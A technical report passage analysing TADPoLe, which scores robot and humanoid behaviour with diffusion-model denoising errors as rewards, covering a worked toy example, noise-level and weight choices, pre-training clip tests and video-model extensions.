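Kong and colleagues still generally prefer the alignment version because it varies less between noise draws. This matters for TADPoLe, which uses one draw per frame. But the equality holds only on average and only for frames from the prompt's distribution. Early in training, when it is most important that the reward favor better behavior, a humanoid flails on the ground, and its frames are far from anything the model would generate for "a person kneeling".

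### A toy case with ideal denoisers

The following example, invented for this report, is simple enough to solve exactly and shows how far the terms can diverge.

Let each frame be a single number x. Without the prompt, frames follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With the prompt, the mean is 2 and the variance 0.25, so nearly all fitting frames lie between 1 and 3. Mix frame and noise equally, z = √0.5·x + √0.5·e0. The ideal denoiser returns the average of all the noise values that could have produced z, which works out as

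eu = 0.71·z and ec = 1.13·(z − 1.41)

Substituting z and averaging over the noise gives, for any frame x:

- error without the prompt = 0.25·x² + 0.25
- error with the prompt = 0.64·(x − 2)² + 0.04
- align = (0.3·x − 1.6)² + 0.09
- rec = error without the prompt − error with the prompt

Three frames are enough to show the pattern:

| Frame | Error without prompt | Error with prompt | align | rec |
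|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, typical without the prompt | 0.25 | 2.60 | 2.65 | −2.35 |
| x = 2, typical with the prompt | 1.25 | 0.04 | 1.09 | 1.21 |
| x = 3.28, well beyond typical | 2.94 | 1.09 | 0.47 | 1.85 |

The alignment term is larger for the frame that doesn't match the prompt. At x = 0 it is more than twice as large as at x = 2, and it keeps growing as x becomes more negative, reaching 4.93 at x = −2. This happens because the conditional denoiser's predictions assume that the prompt is true. Given a noisy version of x = 0, it predicts that the original frame was near 2 and that the added noise was large and negative. The unconditional denoiser doesn't make this assumption, so the two predictions differ widely. Changing the noise level doesn't help, because the alignment term is larger at x = 0 than at x = 2 for every level short of pure noise, where both values are zero.

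The reconstruction term scores the misfit correctly but peaks too high, at x = 3.28, more than two and a half standard deviations above the typical fitting frame. Frames that far out are rare with the prompt, but they are so much rarer without it that the ratio is still high. Using a single noise level explains only part of this error, because the exact log-likelihood ratio also peaks too high, at x = 2.67. A policy that maximised it would take whatever distinguishes kneeling from other poses further than people normally do.

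Only the plain conditional error is best at x = 2. This doesn't justify using it, because the toy frames have no grass or sky that could distort it.

In the toy case, align and rec both average 1.11 over all frames from the prompt's distribution, which also confirms the result about averages. But the two terms can rank individual frames in opposite orders, even when both frames fit the prompt. At x = 1.5, align is 1.41 and rec is 0.61, while at x = 2.5, align is 0.81 and rec is 1.61.

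TADPoLe's full reward follows the alignment term in this example. Dividing all the toy errors by 2000 brings them to a realistic size. With w1 = 2000 and w2 = 200, the reward for the averaged terms is then symlog(align) + symlog(0.1·rec), where align and rec are the values in the table. The reward is 1.08 at x = 0, 0.85 at x = 2 and 0.55 at x = 3.28, so the misfit at x = 0 gets the highest reward.

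### Why real networks may behave differently

If Stable Diffusion behaved like the toy denoisers, TADPoLe should have taught the humanoid to avoid kneeling, but it didn't. The toy case assumes that every frame paired with the prompt fits it, which is clearly unrealistic. Image captions from the web are often wrong or irrelevant, so a network trained on them should learn to discount a caption that the picture plainly contradicts.

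This is easy to add. Suppose that 10% of the frames captioned with the prompt are random ones from the unconditional distribution, and that the denoisers are still ideal. The alignment term changes a good deal:

| Frame | align, all captions correct | align, 10% of captions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| x = −2 | 4.93 | 0.15 |
| x = 0 | 2.65 | 0.96 |
| x = 1 | 1.78 | 1.12 |
| x = 2 | 1.09 | 0.90 |

For the frame at −2, the denoiser now treats the caption as probably wrong and mostly disregards it. The two predictions stay close together, much as Luo and colleagues suppose they do when the network detects nothing in the frame that matches the prompt. Their intuition can therefore hold for ideal denoisers too if the training captions are unreliable enough, but only for frames that are clearly wrong. The near miss at x = 1 scores highest of the four frames, and the fitting frame at x = 2 still scores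 slightly below the misfit at x = 0. A reward like this would lead a policy away from hopeless behaviour but might leave it short of the goal. Whether Stable Diffusion's reward has this shape is an empirical question that comparing a good frame with a terrible one can't answer.

Luo and colleagues' direct evidence comes from such comparisons. They computed the full reward across all noise levels, first for one image with a matching and a mismatched prompt, then for one prompt with a matching and a mismatched image. In both cases the matching pair scored substantially higher at middle noise levels, but the difference was small at the lowest and highest levels. This contradicts the first version of the toy case, though it rests on only two comparisons.

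They concede part of the problem when they explain the low end of the noise range. When a frame that fits the prompt has little noise, the model can already recover it without the prompt, so the prompt adds nothing. They note that the reward may then fall as the fit improves. They regard this as a defect of low noise levels, but in the toy case with correct captions it happens at every noise level.

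Larger tests of the alignment quantity are also encouraging. In *Information Theoretic Text-to-Image Alignment*, Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2024) used a weighted sum of ‖ec − eu‖² over noise levels to rank 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images for each of 700 prompts. They then took the first, middle and last image in each ranking and ranked these three again with two established measures: BLIP-VQA, which asks a vision-language model questions about the image, and HPS, which predicts human preferences. The alignment ranking ordered about 70% of pairs the same way as BLIP-VQA and 84% the same way as HPS (Kendall's τ of 0.4 and 0.68).

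Wang and colleagues also showed 46 people the top-ranked image from each measure and let them choose as many images as they liked. The alignment quantity did well for a score that needs no extra model. Participants chose its top image 69% of the time, compared with 74% for BLIP-VQA's and 52% for HPS's.

This result doesn't transfer directly to a policy, though. The model had generated every image from the same prompt used to score it, so the images came from the prompt's own distribution, where in theory align and rec already agree on average. Wang and colleagues also computed the score from the noisy intermediate versions of each image during generation, whereas TADPoLe adds noise to a finished frame that the model didn't generate.

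Kong and colleagues tested the alignment term on real photographs, using Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same model TADPoLe uses. For each photograph, the task was to choose between a correct caption and one that swaps two things, such as which object is on top of the other. On relations between objects, the alignment term gave 69.1% accuracy, while the plain-error method of Krojer and colleagues was at chance, with 50.0%. So in real networks, the alignment term can detect differences in how well a caption fits an image that the error alone misses. However, a reward has to compare different images for the same caption, which this task does not test.

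The most telling evidence may be a set of pictures that Luo and colleagues include to build intuition. They took a video of the simulated dog walking and another of it falling over, added noise up to level 500 to each frame, and had Stable Diffusion fully denoise them with the prompt "a dog walking". The reward uses only a single prediction, so full denoising exaggerates what happens during training. The model reconstructed the walking dog fairly accurately, but where the dog had collapsed on the floor, the model tended to draw dogs standing upright or walking. At level 700, the model invented much of the picture in both cases but kept more of the original structure for the walking dog.

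Luo and colleagues take this as support for their reward, since the difference between the original frame and the redrawn one separates good behaviour from bad. The difference does separate them, but it corresponds to the conditional error, ‖ec − e0‖², which enters the reward only through the reconstruction term, which has the smaller weight. The pictures are worrying for the alignment term. If the model redraws a fallen dog as standing because of the prompt, but would have left it on the floor without the prompt, then ec and eu are far apart on the failed frame, and the alignment term rewards the fall, just as it rewards x = 0 in the toy case.

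The pictures are inconclusive because they don't show what the model generates without a prompt. If it tends to generate upright dogs anyway, the two predictions may be close. Plotting align and rec separately for the two videos would show whether they are, but Luo and colleagues plot only the combined reward, and only for other images.

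## Choosing the noise level, weights and prompt, and testing them on recorded behaviour

The noise level, the two weights, the prompt and the look of the simulated world all affect whether the reward separates a walking dog from a fallen one. Finding good settings by training takes a lot of compute, because training one humanoid requires running the diffusion network about four million times. Scoring recorded videos takes far less compute and can rule out some bad settings before training starts.

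### Noise level

For poses, Luo and colleagues draw a new noise level between 400 and 500 for every frame. With Stable Diffusion's usual constants, the frame makes up about 43% of the noisy latent's variance at level 400 and 28% at level 500. They chose this range because with too little noise, the prompt adds nothing for a well-fitting frame, as the previous section noted. With too much noise, they suggest, the network fills in general structure regardless of the prompt, so the predictions ec and eu are again close together.

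The explanation for low noise is well supported. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model TADPoLe uses, and removed the prompt from the later part of the process. They then measured how similar the results were to the normal images, using CLIP:

| Prompt removed | Similarity to the normal image |
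|---|---|
| below level 400 | 0.998 |
| below level 600 | 0.986 |
| below level 800 | 0.902 |
| throughout | 0.550 |

The explanation for high noise is doubtful. Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) found in *eDiff-I* that their text-to-image model attended strongly to the prompt at high noise levels, where the rough layout forms, and weakly at low ones. *ELROND* (2026) measured the gradient that reaches a word of the prompt, which is roughly how much a small change to that word would matter. This gradient generally grew with the noise level and peaked at the highest levels.

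At high noise levels, the prompt still strongly affects the network's prediction, but the frame hardly does. Given a prompt about kneeling, the network will predict much the same kneeling person whether the frame showed someone kneeling or standing, so every frame earns a similar reward. This would explain Luo and colleagues' plots, in which matching and mismatched pairs score about the same at the highest noise levels.

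A little algebra shows how the two effects combine. Each noise prediction implies a clean picture. If xc is the picture implied with the prompt and xu the one without it, then z = a·x + b·e0 gives

align = (a/b)²·‖xc − xu‖²

As the noise level rises, the two pictures differ more, but the factor (a/b)² shrinks from about 0.74 at level 400 to 0.38 at level 500 and 0.005 at the highest level. During image generation, the growing difference seems to outweigh the shrinking factor, since Yi and colleagues found that ec − eu gets shorter as the noise falls. The factor also nearly halves within TADPoLe's range, so drawing the level at random may add variation to the reward that is unrelated to the frame.

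Yi and colleagues argue that the difference shrinks because the picture comes to match the prompt early on, leaving the prompt little to correct. This would be a problem for TADPoLe, because a frame that already fits the prompt should then get a small alignment term. But during generation the noise falls while the fit improves, so their measurement can't separate the two causes. Separating them would require scoring good and bad frames at the same noise level.

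A middle noise level also works best for recognising human actions from the positions of body joints. *Frequency-Enhanced Diffusion Models* (2026) does this with a single noise prediction at a fixed level between 0 and 50. On one standard dataset, accuracy was 84.6% at level 10, 87.8% at level 25 and 72.4% at level 50. Too much noise did more harm than too little because it destroyed the overall shape of the body.

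The best range of noise levels depends on the model. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3 medium, whose noise scale runs from 0 to 1. The model changed the picture to suit the caption while keeping its structure only between about 0.73 and 0.93. At lower noise levels it didn't change the picture, and at higher levels it lost the original. Replacing Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a newer model therefore means searching for the range again.

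TADPoLe's own noise range for the robot arm is not quite settled. According to the paper, the robot-arm tasks reuse the pose set-up without modification. But the example commands in the released code, brown-palm's *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning (TADPoLe)*, set a base noise level of 400 for poses and 500 for the arm. Anyone reproducing the arm results should probably start with the code's value of 500.

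### Weights and normalisation

Besides keeping the reward on a convenient scale, the weights set the balance between the alignment and reconstruction terms. Luo and colleagues tried five combinations and scored the resulting policies by the benchmark's hand-written rewards:

| w1 (alignment) | w2 (reconstruction) | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 200 | 262.2 | 226.3 |
| 2000 | 1000 | 195.9 | 152.3 |
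| 2000 | 2000 | 218.2 | 90.2 |
| 1000 | 2000 | 240.1 | 121.2 |
| 200 | 2000 | 249.8 | 2.7 |

For comparison, policies trained directly on the hand-written rewards score 288 for standing and 275 for walking.

Standing is a poor task for choosing weights, because even reversing their emphasis lowers performance by only 12 points. Walking is much more sensitive, and its performance collapses under the same reversal. Noise may be the reason, though nobody has tested this. In the invented frame from the previous section, align = 0.0004 and rec = 0.0003. Flipping the sign of rec lowers the reward from 0.65 to 0.53 under the chosen weights, but from 0.55 to −0.39 under the reversed weights. If the sign of rec often changes between noise draws, the reversed reward will fluctuate widely even when the agent holds still.

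The collapse to 2.7 is almost certainly real, but the ranking of the other four settings may be partly luck. In the main experiments, five walking runs with the chosen weights averaged 146 (standard deviation 48), below the 152 that one of the rejected settings reached in the table. The table also has no row in which either weight is zero, so we can't tell from it whether the reconstruction term is needed.

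These weights suit squared errors that are averaged over the latent's entries, and can become useless if the code sums them instead. The paper writes the alignment term as a squared length, which is a sum, but describes it as a mean squared error. The latent of a 512-pixel frame has 16,384 entries, so summing would make both terms 16,384 times larger. A builder can catch this error by computing both terms on some recorded frames and checking that w1·align is mostly around 1 or below.

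Normalisation, like the weights, matters mostly for walking, as the comparison in the previous section showed. Symlog limits the influence of rare frames with very large terms. Without it, the weighted alignment term would be 10 for a frame with align = 0.005, compared with 0.8 for the invented frame above. With symlog, these values become 2.4 and 0.59.

Because symlog applies to each noise draw separately, it also slightly favours frames whose score depends less on the noise, whether or not they fit the prompt better. Suppose w1·align is always 1 for one frame and alternates between 0 and 2 for another. Both average 1, but after symlog the steady frame averages 0.69 and the variable one 0.55.

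### Ground-truth rewards in the tuning

Luo and colleagues call the method zero-shot, but they used the benchmark's hand-written rewards to tune it. They chose the weights based on the standing and walking scores, which also supported the choice of symlog. For walking, they tried four video window lengths and reported the best one for each task. In the robot-arm tasks, the training reward also includes the simulator's success signal.

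"Zero-shot" is a fair description for kneeling and the splits, because the tuning used no scores for these poses, although the settings had already worked with the same body, scenery and diffusion model. The label is too generous for standing and walking, because the same kind of score was used both to help choose the settings and to measure the result. The standing dog is a better test of whether the settings transfer, because its weights were carried over from the humanoid.

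The knowledge of what walking looks like still comes from the diffusion model, because choosing two weights can't supply it. The more serious problem is that someone who wants a reward for a new robot, and has no hand-written one, can't repeat this tuning and has to hope that the published settings carry over.

### Scenery and wording

TADPoLe adds sky and grass to the simulator, and brown-palm supplies the two image files and the modified simulator files that load them. The new scenery is a simple way to narrow the domain gap and doesn't change the physics. But the published TADPoLe results for the humanoid and the dog all use it, so they don't show how much it helped.

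A builder can also narrow the gap by choosing words that suit the rendering. In *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*, a follow-up to TADPoLe, Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) list "a pharaoh hound walking" as an alternative to "a dog walking", and "an action figure walking" as an alternative to "a humanoid walking". A pharaoh hound is a lean, short-haired breed with upright ears. Presumably the simulated dog looks more like one than like a typical photographed dog, and the simulated humanoid looks more like a toy than a person. The paper does not compare the wordings, so the benefit is a guess.

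Prompts for the robot arm vary too. TADPoLe uses phrases that don't mention the arm, such as "closing a door", while the follow-up uses "a robot arm closing a door". The longer prompt describes the picture more accurately, but it might make the reward worse if most of it comes from having a robot arm in the frame, whatever the door is doing.

Luo and colleagues' warning about rewards that reflect only the noun in a prompt applies here, and they have no way to control how much each word counts. But they also trained humanoids on two longer versions of the standing prompt, one asking for hands above the head and the other for hands on the hips, and the policies held their hands in the two different positions. The hands-on-hips policy first learned to stand, by 1.5 million steps, and had its hands in place by two million. Words other than the noun can therefore affect what a policy learns, at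 least when they describe something visible in a single frame.

To check before training whether the reward responds only to the noun in a prompt, a builder can score a walking clip and a standing clip with two prompts, "a dog" and "a dog walking". If the walking clip leads by the same margin under both prompts, the word "walking" isn't affecting the margin. The test compares margins because rewards for different prompts aren't on the same scale.

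### Ranking recorded clips before training

Luo and colleagues describe a cheap test in the 2025 follow-up, which they call policy discrimination. It takes one video of expert behaviour and one of poor behaviour in the same environment:

1. Choose a prompt that describes the expert's behaviour.
2. Compute the reward for both videos under many combinations of settings.
3. Keep the settings under which the expert video scores higher.
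4. Train the policy with those settings.

They use it to choose the noise level and, because they work with video models, the length and spacing of the frame windows. The method works equally well for a still-image model, where the search is mainly over noise levels and prompts. Videos of intermediate quality can be added if available.

Scoring every frame of two 300-frame clips once takes 1,200 runs of the network, because each frame needs two predictions. Trying ten noise levels takes 12,000 runs, about 0.3% of the number needed to train a humanoid once.

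The selected noise levels varied between 500 and 700, depending on the version of the video model and sometimes on the body, which is another reason not to copy a level from a paper without checking it. Luo and colleagues also report that settings found this way carried over to new prompts in the same environment "without issue", though they give no figures. If that is generally true, a builder needs clips of only one familiar behaviour to set up rewards for many unfamiliar ones. The expert clip is still a kind of demonstration, even if the policy never trains on it.

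The test needs enough noise draws to be meaningful. Wang and Chen show that a diffusion classifier can change its answer for the same image when the noise changes, and a reward based on one draw has the same weakness. Here is an invented example. Suppose that frames from the good clip earn 0.62 on average and frames from the bad clip 0.55, and that single rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.15. With n independent draws from each clip, the difference in standard errors is

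(0.62 − 0.55) / (0.15·√(2/n))

| Draws from each clip | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 37 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 5.7 |

With one frame from each clip, the good frame would score higher only about 63% of the time if the variation is normal. With 300 frames from each, the ranking is almost certain to be correct. Using the same noise arrays and levels for both clips should help further. If that gave the paired rewards a correlation of 0.5, the gap between the 300-frame means would rise from 5.7 to 8.1 standard errors.

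But a difference of 5.7 standard errors shows only that these two clips differ in average reward, not that good behaviour in general beats bad behaviour, because there is just one example of each. Searching over settings makes this problem worse. Suppose a builder tries ten noise levels with three prompts, and the reward doesn't depend on the behaviour at all. About half of the 30 settings would rank one pair of clips correctly for irrelevant reasons, such as how much grass is in view. If the settings had to rank six unrelated pairs correctly, the expected number that succeed by chance would fall to about 0.5. It is better to use computation on more pairs than on more draws from the same pair, and to keep a few pairs aside until the settings are fixed.

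### Clips that isolate the goal

An expert clip and a failed clip usually differ in many ways. A walking dog is upright, moving and high in the frame, while a fallen dog is none of these. A reward that only detected upright dogs would pass the test, but a policy trained on it could learn to stand still.

Pairs of clips that differ in one respect are more informative. Most simulators let the user set joint angles and object positions directly, so many of these clips don't require a trained policy.

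| Property | Clip A | Clip B | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | kneeling on grass | kneeling on a plain floor | about equal |
| Pose | kneeling | squatting, in the same place | A higher for "a person kneeling" |
| Motion | walking | one mid-stride frame, held still | A higher for "a person walking" |
| Goal | arm beside a closed drawer | same arm position, drawer open | A higher for "closing a drawer" |

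An image model scores each frame separately, so it is unlikely to pass the motion test for the right reason. The held frame may score higher than the moving clip if it shows the moment of the stride that looks best in a still image.

The last row is the most important for manipulation, because the arm's pose is the same in both clips and only the outcome differs. The wording of its prompt is also a problem, because "closing a drawer" describes an activity, and a photo with that caption probably shows a hand on a half-open drawer. A policy that hovers there could get more reward than one that closes the drawer. A builder should therefore try "a closed drawer" as well, and include a clip in which the drawer is nearly shut.

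Intermediate clips matter for poses too. In the toy case with some wrong captions, the alignment term was highest for a near miss and lowest for the worst frame, so that reward would have passed a test with only one perfect and one terrible clip. A series running from standing to halfway down to kneeling would be more likely to reveal the misplaced peak. Recording the alignment and reconstruction terms separately also helps, since their sum can hide that one of them ranks the clips backwards.

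Even a thorough set of clips covers only recorded behaviour, and training will produce frames that nobody anticipated. Passing these tests therefore justifies starting training, but it doesn't show that the result can be trusted.

### Checking what the model redraws

To help explain why one clip scored higher than another, Luo and colleagues suggest a visual check called continued denoising. They add noise to a recorded video as they would for the reward, but instead of stopping after one prediction, they let the model remove the noise step by step until the video is clean. They use a noise level of 700, 16 frames and 10 denoising steps. Frames at level 700 look like pure noise to a human viewer, so anything recognisable in the result comes from faint traces of the original, from the prompt or from the model's general knowledge.

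In one example, a video model adapted to the robot arm's environment receives a noisy clip and the prompt "a robot arm pushing a button". The model redraws the button, although the adaptation data contained no buttons. If it removed the button or turned it into something else, the reward could hardly depend on whether the arm pressed it.

The check is more useful with several prompts. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* uses almost the same procedure on still images, redrawing each one with a correct and an incorrect caption. It also turns classifier-free guidance off so that the pictures reflect the plain conditional prediction used in classification. For TADPoLe, adding an empty prompt would be especially helpful, because it would help show whether the model redraws the fallen dog as standing only because of the prompt. If so, the alignment term may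 reward the fall.

Luo and colleagues also quantify the check with Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how far a set of generated videos is from a set of real ones. They suggest that a lower distance should indicate a better-adapted model. But the distance seems to be a poor guide to the quality of the reward, because a model can reproduce a scene accurately and still give a poor measure of whether a robot arm is doing what the prompt describes. Of six versions of the video model that they compared on robot-arm tasks, a small one trained only on videos from that environment had the lowest distance (603 on familiar tasks), and the unadapted model had the highest (2,700). Yet policies trained with the small model's reward succeeded 30% of the time, the lowest rate of the six, compared with 40% for policies trained with the unadapted model's reward.

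## Scoring motion with text-to-video models

Luo and colleagues built Video-TADPoLe for walking because a still frame doesn't show speed and often doesn't show direction. Robot-arm tasks have the same problem, since a picture of an arm beside a half-open door doesn't show whether the arm is opening or closing it.

A clip of an opening door played backwards shows a closing door, but it contains the same frames. A reward that scores frames one at a time therefore gives both clips the same total, apart from random noise and the slight discounting of later rewards. This is true for any prompt and any image model, including CLIP. Such a reward can still teach a robot arm to close a door if frames of a nearly shut door score higher than frames of an open one, but it rewards the door's position rather than its movement.

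### The reward for a window of frames

Video-TADPoLe uses AnimateDiff, which adds a motion module to Stable Diffusion 1.5 so that the prediction for one frame can draw on its neighbours. For windows of n frames, the reward works as follows:

1. Take n consecutive rendered frames and encode them.
2. Add a separate noise array to each frame, all at the same noise level.
3. Run the video model on the whole window, once with the prompt and once without.
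4. Compute the alignment and reconstruction terms for each frame, as in the single-frame method.
5. Move the window along by one frame and repeat.
6. Average each frame's scores over all the windows that contain it.

Take n = 4 and the agent's tenth action, which leads to frame 11. Four windows contain this frame. With invented values and the usual weights of 2000 and 200, the scores are:

| Window | Position of frame 11 | align | rec | Score |
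|---|---|---|---|---|
| frames 11–14 | first | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.65 |
| frames 10–13 | second | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.71 |
| frames 9–12 | third | 0.0006 | −0.0002 | 0.75 |
| frames 8–11 | fourth | 0.0003 | −0.0001 | 0.45 |

The first row reuses the invented frame from the earlier sections. The reward for the tenth action is the average of the four scores, 0.64.

Luo and colleagues average in this way so that the reward reflects how well a frame fits as the start, middle or end of a movement. Because each window has its own noise, the average should also vary less than a score from a single draw. However, the reward for the tenth action depends on frames 12 to 14, which result from the next three actions, so a good action can lose reward if the actions just after it are bad.

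Each window needs scoring only once, since its four frame scores contribute to the rewards of four different actions, but a 300-frame episode still has 297 windows. To reduce the computation, Luo and colleagues describe a stride, the number of frames the window moves between scorings. Their 2025 follow-up uses windows of 8 consecutive frames with a stride of 4, so windows start at frames 1, 5, 9 and so on, and most frames fall in two windows. This reduces the number of windows in the episode to 74.

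### Window length and noise level

In the first paper, Luo and colleagues tried windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames. Windows of 8 or more did consistently worse. With these, the agent learned a coherent movement and repeated it, but its pose fitted the text less well. A window of 4 worked best for the dog. Scores for the other lengths would have been useful. A single frame contains no motion, so comparing windows of 1 and 4 with the same video model would test fairly directly whether the reward uses motion.

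The follow-up's use of 8 frames doesn't overturn the earlier finding. Its walking scores for the unadapted video model are nearly identical to those in the first paper, so they were probably reused, and its new walking runs use adapted models. Nobody seems to have compared 4-frame and 8-frame windows with everything else equal.

The noise level is also higher for video. The first paper draws it between 500 and 600, compared with 400 to 500 for still images, and the follow-up uses 700 for the robot arm. Luo and colleagues suggest that neighbouring frames reveal structure to the model, because each frame has different noise and a part of the dog hidden in one may be visible in the next. More noise makes the prediction harder again and forces the model to rely on the prompt and on what it has learned about motion. In support, they show AnimateDiff reconstructing the simulated dog at high noise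 levels more faithfully than Stable Diffusion does.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If the agent stood still, the frames in a window would differ only in their noise, and averaging four of them would cut the noise variance to a quarter. With Stable Diffusion's usual constants, four frames at noise level 650 would then reveal as much as one frame at level 450, and eight frames would reveal that much at about level 740. The frames reveal less when the agent moves, so these levels are upper limits.

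If the explanation is right, longer windows need more noise. The first paper kept the noise range at 500 to 600 for every window length, so its 8-frame windows may have done badly because the model could reconstruct them without using the prompt. That would reconcile the two papers' results, but neither paper tests it.

The leaked structure may also be mostly appearance and pose. Extra frames can help the model recognize the dog without making the reward more sensitive to how the dog moves.

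### Does the error respond to physics?

*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video models have lower denoising error on physically possible events than on impossible ones. It used matched videos rendered in Blender, a 3D graphics program. In one scenario, the valid video shows a ball dropping and bouncing normally. In the invalid versions, the ball bounces too high, passes through the floor or jumps to another height, or the video's frames are scrambled. The camera, lighting and textures stay the same across versions. There are 12 scenarios covering solid objects, cloth, fluids and shadows, with ten variations of each.

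For each pair, they added the same noise to both videos at ten noise levels, gave the model a prompt describing the valid event, and averaged the squared errors. The model gets a pair wrong if the valid video's error is at least as high as the invalid one's. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. These are the results for six of the 12 models, in percent:

| Model | All scenarios | Cloth waving | Cube hitting a pile of balls | Orbiting shadow |
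|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 60.8 | 78.6 | 61.1 | 71.7 |
| ModelScope | 52.9 | 84.3 | 78.9 | 33.3 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 49.8 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 23.3 |
| LTX | 44.7 | 48.6 | 18.9 | 75.0 |
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | 43.8 | 34.3 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| Hunyuan | 43.6 | 77.1 | 50.0 | 38.3 |

AnimateDiff, which supplies Video-TADPoLe's reward, ranked last of the 12 models and did worse than guessing. Even the best model was wrong on more than 40% of pairs. But AnimateDiff's last place may be partly due to the choice of scenarios. On IntPhys, an older set of possible and impossible events, its error rate was 43.9%, the third lowest of nine models, while Hunyuan's was 30.5%.

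An error rate near 80% means that the denoising error is usually lower for the impossible video, not that it is unaffected by the violation. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible events can be visually simpler. Some of the invalid flags have sections that suddenly freeze, and motionless cloth is presumably easier to denoise than rippling cloth. This is the same problem as with the kneeling figure in thick grass, but with simple motion instead of a simple background.

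In Yuan and colleagues' table, the error rate averaged over the 12 models is 66% for waving cloth, 59% for the cube hitting the balls, and 51% for river flow, the worst of the fluid scenarios. These figures suggest that fluids are not the weakest area, although the paper names them as such. Models did best on shadows. Among types of violation, results varied most between models for scrambled frame order and other breaks in time.

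Most models did better with more frames, in tests that ranged from 8 to 64 frames. This is discouraging for Video-TADPoLe, which uses windows of at most 8. AnimateDiff did worse than random guessing in the main comparison, even with 16 frames.

The test is only indirectly relevant to training an agent. A simulator enforces its own physics, so the policy can't produce a ball that jumps through the floor, and the reward doesn't need to detect one. The results do show how the error responds when movement changes but appearance barely does. A more direct test for a walking reward would compare a clip with its reversed version, or a slow walk with a fast one.

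Even if a model always had lower denoising error on valid videos than on invalid ones, the reward might barely reflect the difference. Yuan and colleagues tried eight wordings of the prompt in four scenarios and found no significant change in the error rates. If the difference in denoising error hardly depends on the prompt, it is probably about the same with and without one. TADPoLe's reconstruction term subtracts one of these errors from the other, so most of the difference would cancel. This is a guess, because Yuan and colleagues compared only reasonable prompts, not an empty one.

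### Physics in the internal activations

Several 2026 studies instead trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of the frozen networks to tell plausible videos from implausible ones.

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the generation process backwards, from a clean video towards noise, and applied linear probes to the activations along the way. The probes averaged 81.3% accuracy on two benchmarks with the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2, a network trained to predict abstract representations of missing parts of videos. Probes on the encoded video itself did no better than guessing, so the information becomes readable only inside the denoising network, most clearly in its middle layers.

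The activations also contain information about speed, which a reward for walking needs. Esmati and colleagues recovered the initial velocity of a simulated ball in flight from the activations with a linear formula, which explained 88% of the variance for Wan and at least 99% for the other two models.

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results for diffusion. They compared LTX with V-JEPA and VideoMAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. On IntPhys2, a model passes a scene only if both possible clips score above both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. With a probe that could compare moments in time, LTX passed 48.4% of scenes, while the best VideoMAE model passed 73.9%. With a linear probe, LTX passed 49.7%, close to the best result. The ranking depends heavily on the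 probe and the benchmark.

The most useful comparison for a reward comes from Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*. They scored the same videos by denoising error and by a small "verifier" network trained on activations from the tenth layer. Human raters had judged whether each video followed physical common sense. The table gives the probability that a plausible video scores above an implausible one, with 0.5 for guessing:

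| Video model | Denoising error | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.554 | 0.684 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.488 | 0.660 |
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | 0.627 | 0.657 |

The verifier has some advantages here. It learned from labelled videos, and Tang and colleagues used the held-out videos to decide when to stop training, which probably inflates its scores. The videos also weren't matched for appearance, which puts the raw error at a disadvantage. Still, for both CogVideoX models, the activations contain information that the output error barely reflects. One likely reason is that the error sums mistakes over every entry of the latent, so differences in texture can outweigh a small difference due to motion.

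A builder could use a probe as the reward, but training it would require labelled clips, so the method would no longer be zero-shot. An already trained probe might not work on simulator footage. When Tang and colleagues trained a linear probe on one generator's videos and tested it on another's, the probability fell from 0.611 to 0.538 on average.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information when it predicts noise. Esmati and colleagues disturbed one layer at a time during generation and used their probes to measure how much less plausible the videos became. The layers with the largest effect were generally not the ones where plausibility was easiest to read.

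The method of adding noise may also matter. When Esmati and colleagues ran the generation process backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the video with only mild loss, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. They argue that the information is clearest along the exact path the model would follow during generation, and that random noise moves the video off this path. TADPoLe adds random noise, but so did Tang and colleagues, who still found a moderate signal with their probes.

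### Flow-matching video models

Many newer video models, including Wan, use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise. The mixture is a straight line between the clean latent x and the noise e0:

z = (1 − s)·x + s·e0

where s runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict v = e0 − x, the direction from the clean latent to the noise. *CoRe* (2026), a paper on reward models for video generators, writes the training loss in this form. Substituting for x gives the noise prediction:

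predicted noise = z + (1 − s)·predicted velocity

Esmati and colleagues define the velocity in the opposite direction, from noise to video, so code that follows their convention needs a minus sign.

With vc and vu for the velocities predicted with and without the prompt, TADPoLe's two terms become

align = (1 − s)²·‖vc − vu‖²

rec = (1 − s)²·(‖vu − v‖² − ‖vc − v‖²)

A builder can also leave out the factor (1 − s)² and score the velocity error directly, as Tang and colleagues do for Wan. At one fixed noise level, this only changes the scale, which new weights can offset. If s varies between draws, the omission gives high noise levels more influence. Stable Diffusion's noise levels 500, 600 and 700 have the same signal-to-noise ratios as s values of about 0.62, 0.70 and 0.77, but these are only starting points for a search.

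The windows need more changes than the formula. In the settings that Yuan and colleagues use, Wan takes 33 frames at a time and LTX takes 161, so a window of 4 would be much shorter than what these models normally process. Some newer encoders also compress time. CogVideoX turns 49 frames into 13 latent frames, so most latent frames cover four rendered ones, and the reward can't separate the actions within those four frames.

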